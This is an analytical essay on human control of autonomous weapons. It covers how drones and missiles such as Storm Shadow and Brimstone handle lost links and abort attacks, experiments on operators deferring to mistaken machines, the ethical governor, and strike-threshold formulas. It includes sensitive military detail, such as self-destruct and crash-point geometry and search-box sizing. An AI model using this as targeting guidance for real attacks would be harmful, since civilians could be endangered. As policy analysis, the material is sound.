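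A weapon that self-destructs as soon as it loses its link may explode above a village that nobody intended to attack, because the operator does not control where terrain, the enemy or the weapon's dive breaks the link. It would be safer for the weapon to fly to a preselected empty area before self-destructing, if it has enough power and can still navigate.

The best response to a lost link probably changes during the flight. A drone that is still searching could circle for two minutes, then fly to an empty marsh and destroy itself. If the link fails a few seconds before impact on a target the operator has marked, continuing the attack is easier to defend, because the operator has just checked the target and little can change in that time. If the link fails a minute before impact, the drone should usually break off the attack unless the target is in a place that civilians cannot enter. The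 2012 American directive's clause on lost communications similarly distinguished targets already selected from new ones.

Such a rule still has a military drawback. If Russian troops learned that a drone broke off whenever it lost contact more than ten seconds before impact, they would try to jam it earlier. Ukrainian units developed target lock to make this kind of jamming less useful, so they would have little reason to accept a long cut-off for attacks on tanks in open fields. A shorter cut-off, or none, may be reasonable there, but attacks on a street where people live need a longer one.

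### The case against a permanent link

Militaries object to weapons that depend on a permanent link to their operators mainly because the enemy can jam the link, take control of it, or trace the operator's transmissions and attack the operator. All three concerns are realistic in Ukraine, and a rule that ignored them would put both soldiers' lives and their missions at risk.

Jamming is a good reason not to require an unbroken link for every attack, but a much weaker reason to leave out the link altogether. A drone can carry an abort channel and still finish its attack if the channel fails. When jammed, such a drone is no harder to stop than one without a channel, and whenever the link works, the operator can prevent a mistake. The channel does add expense, weight and power consumption, which matters more for a cheap drone than for a cruise missile.

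Hijacking is more serious, because an enemy who could send false commands might turn the weapon on the people who launched it. The usual defence is to encrypt the link. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition* (2024), a datasheet, lists strong encryption and a radio that hops between frequencies, which should also make jamming harder. Designers could also make the emergency channel accept only an order to cancel, so that an enemy who broke into it could waste the weapon but not choose a new target. The channel would still need protection, because an army might lose hundreds of drones this way in a single attack.

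The danger to operators is harder to remove. An operator who steers a drone by radio has to transmit, and the enemy can look for the source. Placing the antenna some distance from the operator helps, as does sending the signal through a satellite. If the drone can fly itself, the operator could also watch its video and transmit only to cancel an attack. This would shorten the exposure, but operators would have to put themselves at risk each time they wanted to spare someone else, and some would hesitate to do so.

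Permissions that expire offer protection when no command can get through. The ceasefire example showed that they are vulnerable to prolonged jamming, but an army can reduce this weakness by varying how long permission lasts. It might last for hours over a stretch of sea that contains only warships, but for a minute or two near a town. The commander would have to know the area well enough to set these periods sensibly.

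Area limits need no link either, but the weapon must be able to determine its position. If jamming disrupts its satellite navigation, it may not detect that it has crossed a boundary. Image-based navigation, which Ukraine and Russia both use to keep their drones flying under jamming, could also keep a drone inside its permitted area. A drone that can find a refinery from stored pictures should be able to turn back at the edge of a city, if its designers program it to.

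Heller's objection would apply even to a perfect link. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, whereas real people in combat suffer from stress, bias and physical limits. He would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". His criticism is a good reason not to assume that an operator will notice every mistake. It is a weaker reason to remove the cancel command, since an operator who only has a veto cannot start a wrongful attack by using it. But the operator can cancel a justified attack by mistake, and if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire, people may die as a result.

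Bode and Watts take nearly the opposite position. They want states to keep people directly assessing each targeting decision in real time, and to limit where and for how long such weapons may operate. Target lock meets part of this standard, because a person looks at the particular target and chooses it. Whether it meets the rest depends on how long control must last. If control must last until impact, the standard would rule out most drones that finish an attack under jamming, including those that lose their link too late for an abort to work. Requiring control until the last moment the weapon could still turn away would be more practical, with exceptions only where the commander has good reason to expect no civilians. If a weapon loses its link before then, the remaining safeguard is an onboard rule that can end the attack without a command, which some missiles already have.

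## Experiments on whether operators correct a mistaken machine

Even with a working link and a few seconds to spare, the operator must notice the mistake and act on it. Armies publish little about whether operators do this in combat, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Some simulations test how many weapons one person can supervise, and others test whether people keep to a correct judgment when a machine contradicts it.

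### Supervising several missiles

A controller who can redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight may have to watch several at once. Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, describes a two-screen simulator for this job. One screen shows a map of the missiles and their targets.

In a two-screen simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. They had to redirect missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing side tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11. The Navy results also suggest that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

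The sailors were redirecting long-range missiles, which is a different task from spotting a wrong target seconds before impact, so their results don't show that one person can safely supervise a dozen weapons of any kind. The slow drone in the earlier abort-window example left its operator 4 seconds to spare. If an operator looks at 12 such drones in turn, for 5 seconds each, a full round takes a minute. To stop a mistaken dive, the operator must already be looking at the right drone when the error becomes visible, or turn to it within the next 4 seconds. That is 9 seconds out of 60, or a 15% chance. With four drones, the chance rises to 45%. An alarm could improve these odds, but only if the software detected that something was wrong.

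Better displays can let one person handle more missiles. In a laboratory evaluation of a redesigned Tomahawk control station, a single operator performed planning and missile-control tasks that traditionally took four people, after only six hours of extra training. This does not show that the operator would catch a misidentified target. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, warned that more information and a faster pace could limit what such operators achieve.

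### When a machine contradicts a person

Even an operator with only one weapon to watch may defer to it. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 university students, then repeated it online with 423 American adults. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each showing whether enemies or civilians were there. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

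A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot disagreed with them in half the rounds regardless of who was right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58.3% of the time and the online group 67.3% of the time. The students' first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing at random. Since there were two possible answers, a robot that contradicts someone who is right 72% of the time is wrong 72% of the time.

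Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had some reason to defer. The task was hard, and they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but also that it was programmed to analyse such images. The online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unsure people will defer to a machine that hasn't been shown to be accurate, but weaker evidence that they would keep deferring after seeing it fail.

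The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a machine that showed its answers in a text box in 65.1%. Making a weapon's display plainer would probably not stop operators from deferring to it when it is wrong.

Participants were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies, which is mildly reassuring. People may therefore be less likely to follow a mistaken machine when it recommends an attack than when it recommends holding fire, at least in a simulation whose instructions showed pictures of children and the damage from a drone strike.

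Participants made up their own minds before hearing from the robot, whereas an operator supervising a weapon usually sees what it has chosen first and then has to find a reason to object. Participants also had to answer in every round, while a supervisor can let an attack proceed by doing nothing.

### Civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, in about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The task was closer to air defence. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of a partly hidden aircraft whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They then usually received advice that was right or wrong at random and was described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that the source had either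 undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested.

People changed their answer in 23% of the cases with advice. This figure includes cases in which the advice agreed with them, so it can't be compared directly with the much higher rates in Holbrook's experiments. Random advice on a question with two answers should contradict a person's first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, as they did in the drone simulation, people changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements.

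Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a moderate AI background relied on AI the most. They estimated that this group changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include corrections of real mistakes, so they measure reliance rather than error. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

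In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

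Civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these trials and cadets in 3.9%, but the trials include those where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. These figures probably overstate how stubborn both groups were. The number of trials roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew, by their account, rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner.

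Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians' score is about what guessing would produce, so many of them had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the machine's advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

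### From the screen to combat

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. The cadets' results cast doubt on that, so it would be wrong to apply the error rate of civilians on a website to a missile crew.

A real crew would not necessarily do better. The experimental advice was wrong half the time, whereas a fielded weapon is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a weapon identify 500 targets correctly may be less ready to question the next identification than a student who has used the machine for ten minutes.

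Fear could also change the result. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not particularly stressful. Participants faced no danger if they held fire, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. None of the experiments reproduced that fear or the influence of orders and military training.

Kahn and colleagues' software asked for a final answer after every piece of advice, so they could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because nothing prompts them to. In an operator-supervised weapon, the most dangerous error may be to keep watching while an attack goes ahead. Their experiment is therefore more informative about weapons that need an operator's approval to attack than about those that attack unless an operator vetoes it. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests of sergeants and of officers later in their careers.

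These experiments are strong evidence that people given the chance to overrule a machine will not always use it well, but they do not reliably show how often a trained crew would miss a particular weapon's mistakes.

### How much a veto contributes

Even an attentive and rational operator may contribute very little. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a way to calculate the operator's share of influence over an outcome using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

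In their example, a weapon labels each object as a target or a non-target, and an operator decides whether to attack it. The formula is:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the weapon's label and Z is whether an attack takes place. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attack before anyone knows the label, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the operator always follows the label, knowing it leaves no uncertainty about the attack, so the human share is 0. The share is 1 if the operator's decisions have no connection with the label. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would also score 1, because the formula measures influence rather than good judgment.

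Suppose one object in five is a real target. Shown one target and one non-target, the weapon would pick out the target 98% of the time and the operator 76% (sensitivities of 3 and 1 in the model). Suppose also that the operator knows how reliable the weapon is and makes the best possible use of both judgments.

Of every 1,000 objects the weapon labels as targets, 133 are not targets. The operator cancels only 5 of these 133 mistaken attacks, along with 2 of the 867 correct ones. Uncertainty about whether an object will be attacked falls from 0.725 bits to 0.016 bits once the label is known. The human share, which is the fraction of uncertainty that remains, is therefore about 2%, even though the operator can stop every attack.

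The operator cancels so few attacks because the weapon is usually right, and a doubtful picture is only weak evidence that it is wrong. The table shows the results of Douer and Meyer's formulas for the same 1,000 labels with three ways of using the veto.

| How the operator decides | Mistaken attacks cancelled, out of 133 | Correct attacks cancelled, out of 867 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both judgments, with the same priorities as the weapon | 5 | 2 |
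| Weighs both judgments, but gives ten times as much weight to avoiding a mistaken attack | 93 | 275 |
| Ignores the weapon's label | 124 | 593 |

The priorities in the first row come from Douer and Meyer's numerical example, in which sparing a non-target is worth two-thirds as much as hitting a target. That weighting would be strange if the non-targets were civilians. The second row shows that a more cautious operator can have a large effect, but only by also cancelling nearly a third of the correct attacks.

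In this example, giving the weapon those cautious priorities would work better than relying on a cautious operator. About 2.8% of the objects it labelled as targets would be non-targets, and it would find 66% of the real targets. With the original weapon and the cautious operator, about 6% of the attacks that go ahead are mistaken, and they hit 60% of the real targets. Where the machine is much better than the operator at recognising objects, improving its settings can protect more people than adding a veto.

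Douer and Meyer calculate that the human share falls below 20% when the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's. The share is about 40% to 60% if both are equally good. It rises to about 60% to 80% if both are equally poor, because the operator gains little from the weapon's label. These figures assume that the operator and the designers have the same priorities.

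Approval and veto are equivalent in the model because it leaves out time and the operator always makes a decision. This simplification is reasonable when the operator is attentive and has plenty of time, but not when the operator is distracted or has lost the link.

The model also contains only targets and objects that look like them. It doesn't include a ceasefire or a bus beside a tank, so a veto that barely improves the identification of tanks could still save the people on the bus. Douer and Meyer likewise conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information.

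Operators may not notice how little they contribute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which the model's figures helped predict both how much people contributed and how responsible they felt, though the feeling of responsibility depended mainly on other subjective factors. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator with little real influence may still be blamed when the system fails. A nominal veto can therefore make it easier to find someone to punish for a mistaken attack without making such an attack much less likely.

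### Training, time and displays

The evidence is most encouraging for training, although the cadet study can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups. Practice at the task itself seems worthwhile. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, versus over 25% for those who got none right. But greater confidence helps only if it is justified, because a confident operator may also reject a useful warning.

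More time alone does not help operators correct a machine. Holbrook's participants could study the final photograph for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. The symbol they needed to remember was no longer visible, so looking longer could not recover it. ARI's proposed minimum decision time would be more useful to an operator who could spend the extra seconds checking a second camera view or calling someone nearer the target. Horowitz and Kahn found slightly more switching in their harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

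Telling people how well a machine has been tested has a small effect. In the nine-country survey, people who heard that the AI had undergone extensive testing changed their answers about 2 percentage points more often than those who heard that testing was continuing. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets paid more attention to this information than the comparable civilians did. A general statement about testing can't show an operator which identifications are doubtful, but an accurate live confidence score might.

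There appears to be little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether such a display helps people stop a mistaken weapon, or whether they catch more errors when they must approve an attack than when they can only veto it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and check it independently. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. This suggests that showing the operator a separate infrared image may be more useful than showing a paragraph on why the software classified a vehicle as a tank.

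Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or to show the answer only when they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing both methods, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures to encourage deliberation reduced overreliance on AI. Their own results give some reason for caution, because their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke. Once a weapon has begun its dive, the operator may also have no time to form a separate opinion.

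Giving each operator fewer weapons to watch has better support, both from the Tomahawk simulation and because the operator can give each weapon more attention. Operators then have a better chance of looking at the right screen while an abort is still possible, although they do not become more sceptical. This approach also requires more staff.

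## Storm Shadow and Brimstone: missiles that abandon an attack on their own

Storm Shadow and Brimstone, both made by the European company MBDA, entered service in the early 2000s and can break off an attack even if no person notices a mistake. Storm Shadow is a Franco-British cruise missile for attacking buildings and bunkers, and Brimstone is a much smaller British missile for attacking armoured vehicles. Before launch, people specify what each missile has to find and what it will do if it finds no match.

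### Storm Shadow: matching a stored picture

Storm Shadow weighs about 1,300 kilograms, flies at about 1,000 kilometres per hour and has a range of more than 250 kilometres. The *Storm Shadow datasheet* (2019) from its manufacturer, MBDA, describes it as a missile for pre-planned attacks on high-value stationary targets. People choose the particular building, so Storm Shadow does not select targets as an autonomous weapon does. It is closer to a Ukrainian drone with target lock, except that its operators have no link to it and cannot redirect it after launch.

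Planners start with exact coordinates and intelligence images of the target, according to Defense Media Network's *Storm Shadow at War*. Keith Morey, an official at the agency that bought the missile for British forces, described the rest of the process in a 2005 defence bulletin from BiP Solutions. The planning system loads the target details into the missile's computer before the aircraft takes off. After release, the missile flies low, navigating by satellite and the shape of the ground. Near the target it discards its nose cone, and an infrared camera photographs the scene. Software compares the image with the stored one, then does so again at higher resolution during the dive.

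The missile uses the comparison both to find its aim point and to confirm that it has arrived at the right place. A mismatch could mean that jamming has thrown off the navigation, smoke is hiding the building, or the stored picture is out of date. The software doesn't have to work out which, because in every case it has no confirmed point to aim at.

If the software finds no valid target, the missile flies to what Defense Media Network calls a "safe crash point". UK Defence Journal's *The use of Storm Shadow missiles by Ukraine* also describes a diversion to prevent collateral damage. In some accounts, the missile diverts only if the risk of collateral damage is also high. An infrared camera can't measure that risk, so planners presumably judge it beforehand. A missile that finds no match might then continue toward an isolated desert bunker but turn away from a headquarters in a city. There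 appears to be no public information on how close the match has to be, or whether planners can adjust this for each mission.

The combat record provides little evidence about this function. British aircraft fired 27 Storm Shadows in Iraq in 2003, after the missile had completed only two of its seven planned test firings, according to FlightGlobal's *MBDA looking at improvements including battle damage assessment capability*. Morey reports that two of the missiles approached a command bunker from different angles and went in through the same hole. The damage from the first apparently did not stop the second from recognising the bunker. That tolerance is useful in a repeat attack, but software that can recognise a bunker despite a hole in the roof will probably also recognise it despite a row of civilian cars outside, and continue the attack.

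Italy fired between 20 and 30 Storm Shadows in Libya in 2011, with a reported success rate of 97%. If that is the share of missiles that succeeded, about one failed. It could have malfunctioned, missed or flown to its crash point. A missile that turned away from the wrong building might well be counted as a failure.

Janes' *MBDA cruise missile falls short in Iraq* reports that in March 2021 an Iraqi news website published photographs of wreckage from a Storm Shadow or its French version, which had apparently fallen short of its target in northern Iraq. The missile could have been on its way to a crash point, or its engine could have failed. No confirmed case of a Storm Shadow diverting in combat appears to be public.

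### Brimstone: searching inside a box

Brimstone is for targets that move, so its crew may know roughly where the enemy vehicles are without a picture of each one. In what CSIS calls its indirect mode, the missile searches an area and its software selects a vehicle, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reached the same conclusion using definitions from campaigners for a ban on such weapons. The British Ministry of Defence disagreed at the time, because its definition required a machine to understand a situation about as well as a person.

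*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing to an American defence audience by the squadron leader in charge of an RAF squadron's weapons, lists the settings for each shot: the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, the point of self-destruction, and the mode of attack. During the search, the missile's radar sweeps the ground ahead. According to an RAF description that Marsh quotes, the software compares each reflection with a known target signature and rejects those that do not match, "such as cars, buses, buildings". The crew can delay the search until the missile has passed over friendly troops, or restrict it to a box on the ground.

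Suppose a crew sets the missile to start searching 12 kilometres from the aircraft, stop at 14 and destroy itself at 15. At roughly 450 metres per second, it would search for between four and five seconds. If the search area contained only two buses and a barn, the missile would find no match and destroy itself about two seconds after the search ended. The crew would have set the limits of the attack but not the criteria for a match, which would come from the stored signatures that engineers had built.

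The box has to allow for the target's movement. At maximum range, an early Brimstone takes about 44 seconds to fly 20 kilometres, and a truck travelling at 20 metres per second could cover almost 900 metres in that time. To be sure of containing the truck, the box would have to extend that far in every direction from the truck's position at launch, covering about 3 square kilometres. CSIS gives Brimstone 2 a range of up to 60 kilometres. If the missile flew at the same speed, the box for a shot at that range would have to cover about 28 square kilometres, so more civilian vehicles could be inside it.

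The newest version, Brimstone 3A, extends the range again, by more than 20%, and keeps the radar seeker, Janes reports. Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, told Parliament in April 2025 that the ministry planned to field Brimstone 3 on the Protector drone late that year and on Typhoon aircraft in late 2026 (Eagle, *Guided Weapons*, 2025). The *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) from the manufacturer, MBDA, still lists a fire-and-forget mode alongside two laser-guided ones.

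### Trials and combat

In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 Brimstones hit their targets. This is good evidence that the missile finds armoured vehicles, but it does not show how reliably it avoids attacking anything else. To measure that, testers would have to fire missiles into search areas containing only buses, tractors and lorries and count how many attacked something.

In later trials of Brimstone 2, one of 11 missiles missed because it was launched too close to the target to have time to acquire it. CSIS does not report whether that missile flew on, crashed or destroyed itself. These outcomes pose very different risks to bystanders, but all three would count as a miss, so test results can hide a self-interruption.

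Commanders have often chosen not to rely on Brimstone's own search. In Afghanistan, British rules of engagement required a person to monitor each attack until impact, Marsh reports, so the RAF had a laser seeker added to guide the missile to a target chosen by an operator. Over Syria and Iraq, the rules required someone to identify the target by sight and lock on to it before launch. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, reports that this kept the missile in laser mode, with an operator in control until impact. Although the missile could reject buses and destroy itself, the RAF still required human control where fighters and civilians were mixed together, partly because somebody had to decide which vehicles belonged to the enemy.

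The best-known use of the radar mode came over Libya in September 2011, when RAF aircraft fired 24 Brimstones at a convoy and destroyed seven or eight vehicles. Some of the other 16 or 17 missiles may have found no matching target left and destroyed themselves. Others probably hit vehicles already burning, although Army Technology says the software reduces the chance of two missiles hitting the same target. CSIS gives a hit rate of over 98% for the whole Libyan campaign, which makes repeated hits the more likely explanation, unless the RAF also counted planned self-destruction as a success. Neither Marsh nor CSIS records any missile destroying itself for lack of a target.

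Ukraine may have provided more cases. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, says the first version of Brimstone can find and kill vehicles in a grid its operators assign. RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* notes experts believe Britain supplied this version. But as with the Switchblade, published footage is likely to favour successful attacks.

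### A truck carrying wounded soldiers

Both missiles abandon an attack when they fail to find what they were programmed to look for. This differs from abandoning it because something they have found may not be a lawful target.

In a hypothetical case, a crew sends a Brimstone to find army trucks on a road behind the front, with the trucks' radar signature stored in its memory. That afternoon, the enemy has assigned one of the trucks solely to carrying wounded soldiers to a hospital. Additional Protocol I protects a vehicle assigned exclusively to medical transport, even if the assignment is temporary. The truck's shape and metal have not changed, so its radar reflection still matches the stored signature. The table shows what the missile would do with this truck and three other vehicles if each were alone in the box.

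| Vehicle in the box | Fits the signature? | What the missile does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck delivering ammunition | Yes | Attacks | It hits a lawful target |
| Army truck carrying only wounded soldiers | Yes | Attacks | It hits a protected vehicle |
| City bus | No | Destroys itself | It spares civilians |
| Army truck partly hidden by a wall | No | Destroys itself | A lawful target escapes |

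A stricter match or a confidence score would not protect the wounded, because the truck carrying them fits the signature as well as the ammunition truck does. A painted red cross would probably not help either, since the radar detects shape and metal rather than colour.

The radar cannot supply the information that should raise doubt here. An operator watching video might see stretchers, or notice that the truck is driving away from the front towards a hospital. A scout might report what the soldiers loaded. Article 57 requires anyone who can stop the attack to cancel it once they know that the truck is protected. The treaty's presumption for doubtful objects would not protect the truck, because it is an army vehicle. If the truck were carrying ammunition as well as wounded, it would probably still be a military objective, and the attacker would have to judge the attack on other grounds.

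Britain's Ministry of Defence was asked in Parliament what prevented a munition that finds targets with its own sensors from confusing military and civilian ones. It replied that "the targeting process, not the weapon" takes account of discrimination, proportionality and precautions, according to the text on Parallel Parliament. The answer was not about Brimstone in particular, but it accurately describes that missile's limits. Planners could keep the search box off the road to the hospital, or decide not to use the radar mode where the enemy is likely to move its wounded.

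However, a judgment made before launch can go out of date. Before a Storm Shadow strike in Iraq in 2021, a check of the area found no sign of civilians, according to a ministry statement in Janes' *Typhoon fires Storm Shadow operationally for first time*. The missile takes about 15 minutes to fly 250 kilometres. If refugees entered the target building five minutes into the flight, the building would still match the stored picture, and the missile would attack. Defense Media Network reports that Storm Shadow planners have wanted a two-way data link so that the missile could be redirected in flight, as the Tomahawk can, partly because civilians might wander into view.

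### Where an abandoned missile lands

A Storm Shadow that abandons its attack still carries a warhead weighing several hundred kilograms to its crash point. Published descriptions do not explain how planners choose that point or whether the warhead explodes there.

The missile must still be able to reach the point after the comparison fails. At 1,000 kilometres per hour, a missile turning with a sideways acceleration of three times gravity (an illustrative figure) would follow a curve with a radius of about 2.6 kilometres. If it began to turn 2 kilometres before the target, it would be only about 900 metres to one side when it drew level with the target. A field beyond the target or well off to the side would be easier to reach than one behind the missile, which would be almost useless. The ground along the way matters too, in case the missile comes down early. In a dense city there may be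 no suitable place. Planners could then choose another weapon, or bring the missile in from another direction so that it turns away over a lake or the sea.

They also have to consider who will be at the crash point when a missile comes down. A field that is empty in a winter satellite picture may be full of farm workers at harvest. It makes sense to check the crash point for civilians as carefully as the target itself, even though few missiles will ever go there. If the warhead does not explode on impact, someone has to warn people about it and clear it, which is hard to arrange on enemy territory.

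The enemy may recover a missile that crashes after abandoning its attack. The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow missile falls into Russian hands* says that recovered hardware reveals things that other intelligence cannot, and could help Russia adapt its defences. An army therefore has a reason to choose a crash point in deep water, or to have the warhead destroy the missile. But the article adds that the design is 20 years old and that Russia surely knew a good deal about it already, so secrecy would be a poor reason to choose a crash point closer to people's homes.

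Brimstone's crew faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the missile weighs about 50 kilograms and its warhead about 6. The crew sets the point along the line of flight where the missile will destroy itself, so they need to check the ground beyond the search box as well as the box. In the earlier example, the missile would destroy itself a kilometre past the end of its search. If there were a village there, the crew could set the self-destruction point closer to the box or fire along a different line.

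## Software that withholds fire when identification is uncertain

Brimstone abandons an attack when nothing in its search box matches the stored signature. Software could also withhold fire when an object matches only weakly, or when the match is strong but the attack would be illegal. The best-known design meant to do both is the ethical governor. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype of it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with funding from the US Army Research Office.

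### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a layer of software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the parts that carry it out. The governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It can allow an attack, change how the robot carries it out, or block it, but it cannot start one.

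The checks run in a fixed order. The robot's recognition system assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. Planners set the required certainty before the mission, and the robot may not attack a target identified with less, although it may move to get a better look. The governor then checks the attack against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single violation blocks it. Next, the governor blocks the attack unless an instruction requires attacking this kind of target. Finally, it compares weapons and release points to find the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If even that combination would cause more harm than the target's importance allows, the robot holds its fire.

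Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because its settings allowed limited civilian harm for a target of that importance.

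Arkin and colleagues acknowledge making "a major assumption" that a robot will be able to identify targets accurately and measure its uncertainty despite the fog of war. They expect this to become possible eventually, but the two scenarios did not test it. In both, the simulated drone had already identified the enemy, so the certainty check never had to stop it from firing. The cemetery rule depended on where the soldiers were standing, so if the funeral had taken place in an ordinary field, the software would have needed to recognise a funeral. The demonstrations therefore show only that software can apply rules to facts it was given.

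In an earlier report, which Schneier (2008) quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". When Hyman, a science and technology writer, later covered the project, Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use it.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that the governor could become a "choke" on lawful attacks, because its constraints cannot cover every situation. This would happen if an instruction were missing, since the governor needs one before it allows an attack. A missing prohibition may instead let an unlawful strike through.

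Musandu's own design includes a "mistaken-abort" rule that works after launch. In his example, a missile is flying towards what appears to be a man planting a roadside bomb, and it breaks off the attack when its software detects that the target is a toddler playing marbles. Other rules hand an attack over to a human operator, or prevent one after a fault in the sensors or software. But Musandu does not propose a method for recognising the toddler, so the mistaken-abort rule depends on the same assumption as the governor.

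### Deriving the threshold

Both designs need a doubt threshold. A designer can derive one by comparing the expected harm from the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, given what the sensors have detected. Let W be the harm from a wrongful strike and M the harm from missing a lawful target, in the same units.

expected cost of striking = (1 − p) × W

expected cost of holding fire = p × M

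Striking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should strike only when p is above 0.99. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the "more likely than not" standard that Norway applies to doubt. A planner who picks 0.9 treats one wrongful strike as equal to nine missed targets, perhaps without realising it.

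The threshold also changes with the stakes. If the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, holding fire might do ten times as much harm. The ratio then falls from 99:1 to 99:10, and the threshold falls to about 0.91. This formula expresses the sliding standard that Sari defends, but it covers only mistakes of identity. It counts a strike on a real tank as harmless, so someone still has to consider the danger to people nearby, such as those in a bus beside the tank.

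### Declining to answer

Recognition software can decline to choose between two answers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this option to C. K. Chow, whose 1957 paper on machines that read characters is listed in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). Such a machine can leave a smudged letter for a clerk. Declining more often should reduce the machine's mistakes, but it leaves the clerk more work.

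A weapon could refer a doubtful target to a person in the same way. Let d be the cost of referring it, including the delay, the chance that the target escapes and the person's own mistakes. Referring is the best choice when d is lower than both the expected cost of striking and the expected cost of holding fire. This produces two thresholds:

hold fire if p < d ÷ M

strike if p > 1 − d ÷ W

refer the case if p lies in between

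With W at 99, M at 1 and d at 0.2, the weapon should hold fire below 0.2, strike above 0.998 and ask a person about everything in between. The option to ask raises the threshold for striking without asking from 0.99 to 0.998, because even a small risk of a wrongful strike justifies a short delay. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) similarly uses two thresholds to sort legal documents.

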